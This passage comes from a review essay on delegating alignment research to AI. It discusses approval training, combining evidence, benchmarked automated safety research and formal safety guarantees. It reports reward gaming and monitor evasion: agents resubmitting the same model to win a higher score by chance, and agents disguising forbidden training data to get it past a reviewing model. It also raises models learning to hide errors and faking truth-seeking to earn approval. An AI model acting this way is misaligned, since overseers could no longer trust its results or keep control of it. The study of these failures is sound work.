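4. People make systematic errors in judgments of this kind, and a model trained on those judgments will learn the errors.
5. In most fields, later work exposes such errors. Here, one overconfident assessment could lead to a catastrophe first.

They add that training for approval concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers miss. Suppose a model's reports contain 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they would miss. If training removes 72 of the noticeable errors, the share that reviewers would miss rises from 20 to 71 percent. There are still only 20 such errors, so this effect alone doesn't make the reports more misleading. The reports become more misleading if training also teaches the model to hide errors, as it seems to have done in the RLHF experiments where people's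 error rates rose.

Combining evidence is also difficult. Suppose a new model initially seems 50 percent likely to be pursuing its own aims, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. But suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, and are worthless if that theory is wrong. If there is still a 20 percent chance that it is wrong, the probability falls only to about 10 percent, even though no single paper contains a mistake. Papers written by copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

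*Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to* argues that graders who don't know the right answer can still reward good habits, such as changing a view when the evidence changes and pointing out important uncertainties. Developers could then test the model by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether it rediscovers later findings. The post concedes that the plan fails if the model only appears to seek the truth in order to earn approval.

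That test is a sensible way to get a quick result from a slow check. However, it covers only findings that people have since recognised as correct, and the objection concerns research they can't judge. A reader of the post also objected that the output to worry about is research that looks good but has subtle faults. A grader who rewards good habits might still approve it. Bowkis and colleagues consider breaking hard questions into easier ones, for example by having two models debate before a human judge. They doubt this is enough, because some of the easier questions still require judgment and the answers may depend on each other.

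### Safety problems that benchmarks can measure

Results on some safety problems are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten such problems, including deception, uncritical agreement with users and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safeguards. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small model to behave better. Each attempt trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

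The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which makes it hard to gain from exploiting just one. For example, results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 average 0.53, but their geometric mean is 0. Methods that significantly reduced general ability were also rejected in the evaluation.

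For all ten problems, the leading method outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always helped in simulated conversations that had not been used to choose them. When the agents optimised against a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who could spend up to eight hours on each idea but could not test and revise it. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers addressed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

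The agents did not need original ideas to succeed. On the problem of uncritical agreement, 98 percent of their methods followed one established approach. In two more runs, the agents could use only methods that another model judged novel enough. In the simulated conversations, the resulting method did much better on one problem and worse on the other.

Monitoring found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. Some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the model that reviewed their plans. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could do more damage.

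They also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks, because Sonnet 5 had optimised against the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the score.

The results are good evidence that some safety research can be delegated, and Bowkis and colleagues don't claim otherwise. People chose which failures to study and which benchmarks to trust before the agents searched for methods. Chen and colleagues accept that agents would have nothing to optimise if nobody knew how to measure a failure. They did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive RL on other tasks.

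### Formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a stricter standard, under which developers of AI systems above some level of risk or ability would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in the systems' safety. Engineers already have to meet high safety standards for critical infrastructure, and some AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous if they fail.

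A *guaranteed safe* system would have three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in that world model. For example, a proof might show that a controller never lets a water tank overflow if at most 50 litres flow in per second. The proof would cover every pattern of inflow up to that limit, which no finite number of tests could do.

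The main objection is that the proof may be the easiest part. If a storm brings in 80 litres per second, the tank can overflow even though the proof has no errors. A specification can also miss its purpose, much as a Lean statement can differ from the theorem somebody meant. Nobody has a formal definition of manipulation. A rule that a chatbot must never change a user's beliefs would be easier to formalise, but it would forbid teaching. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers can't directly measure a powerful model's alignment. The same problem arises here, because someone has to judge whether the formal property is a good substitute.

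Writing the assumptions down is still useful because the engineers would know when the guarantee stops applying. They could measure the inflow and shut the valve if it passed 50 litres per second. This makes the proposal promising for systems with a narrow task and measurable surroundings. But a general assistant affects what people believe and do, and no existing world model predicts that well enough to support a comparable proof.
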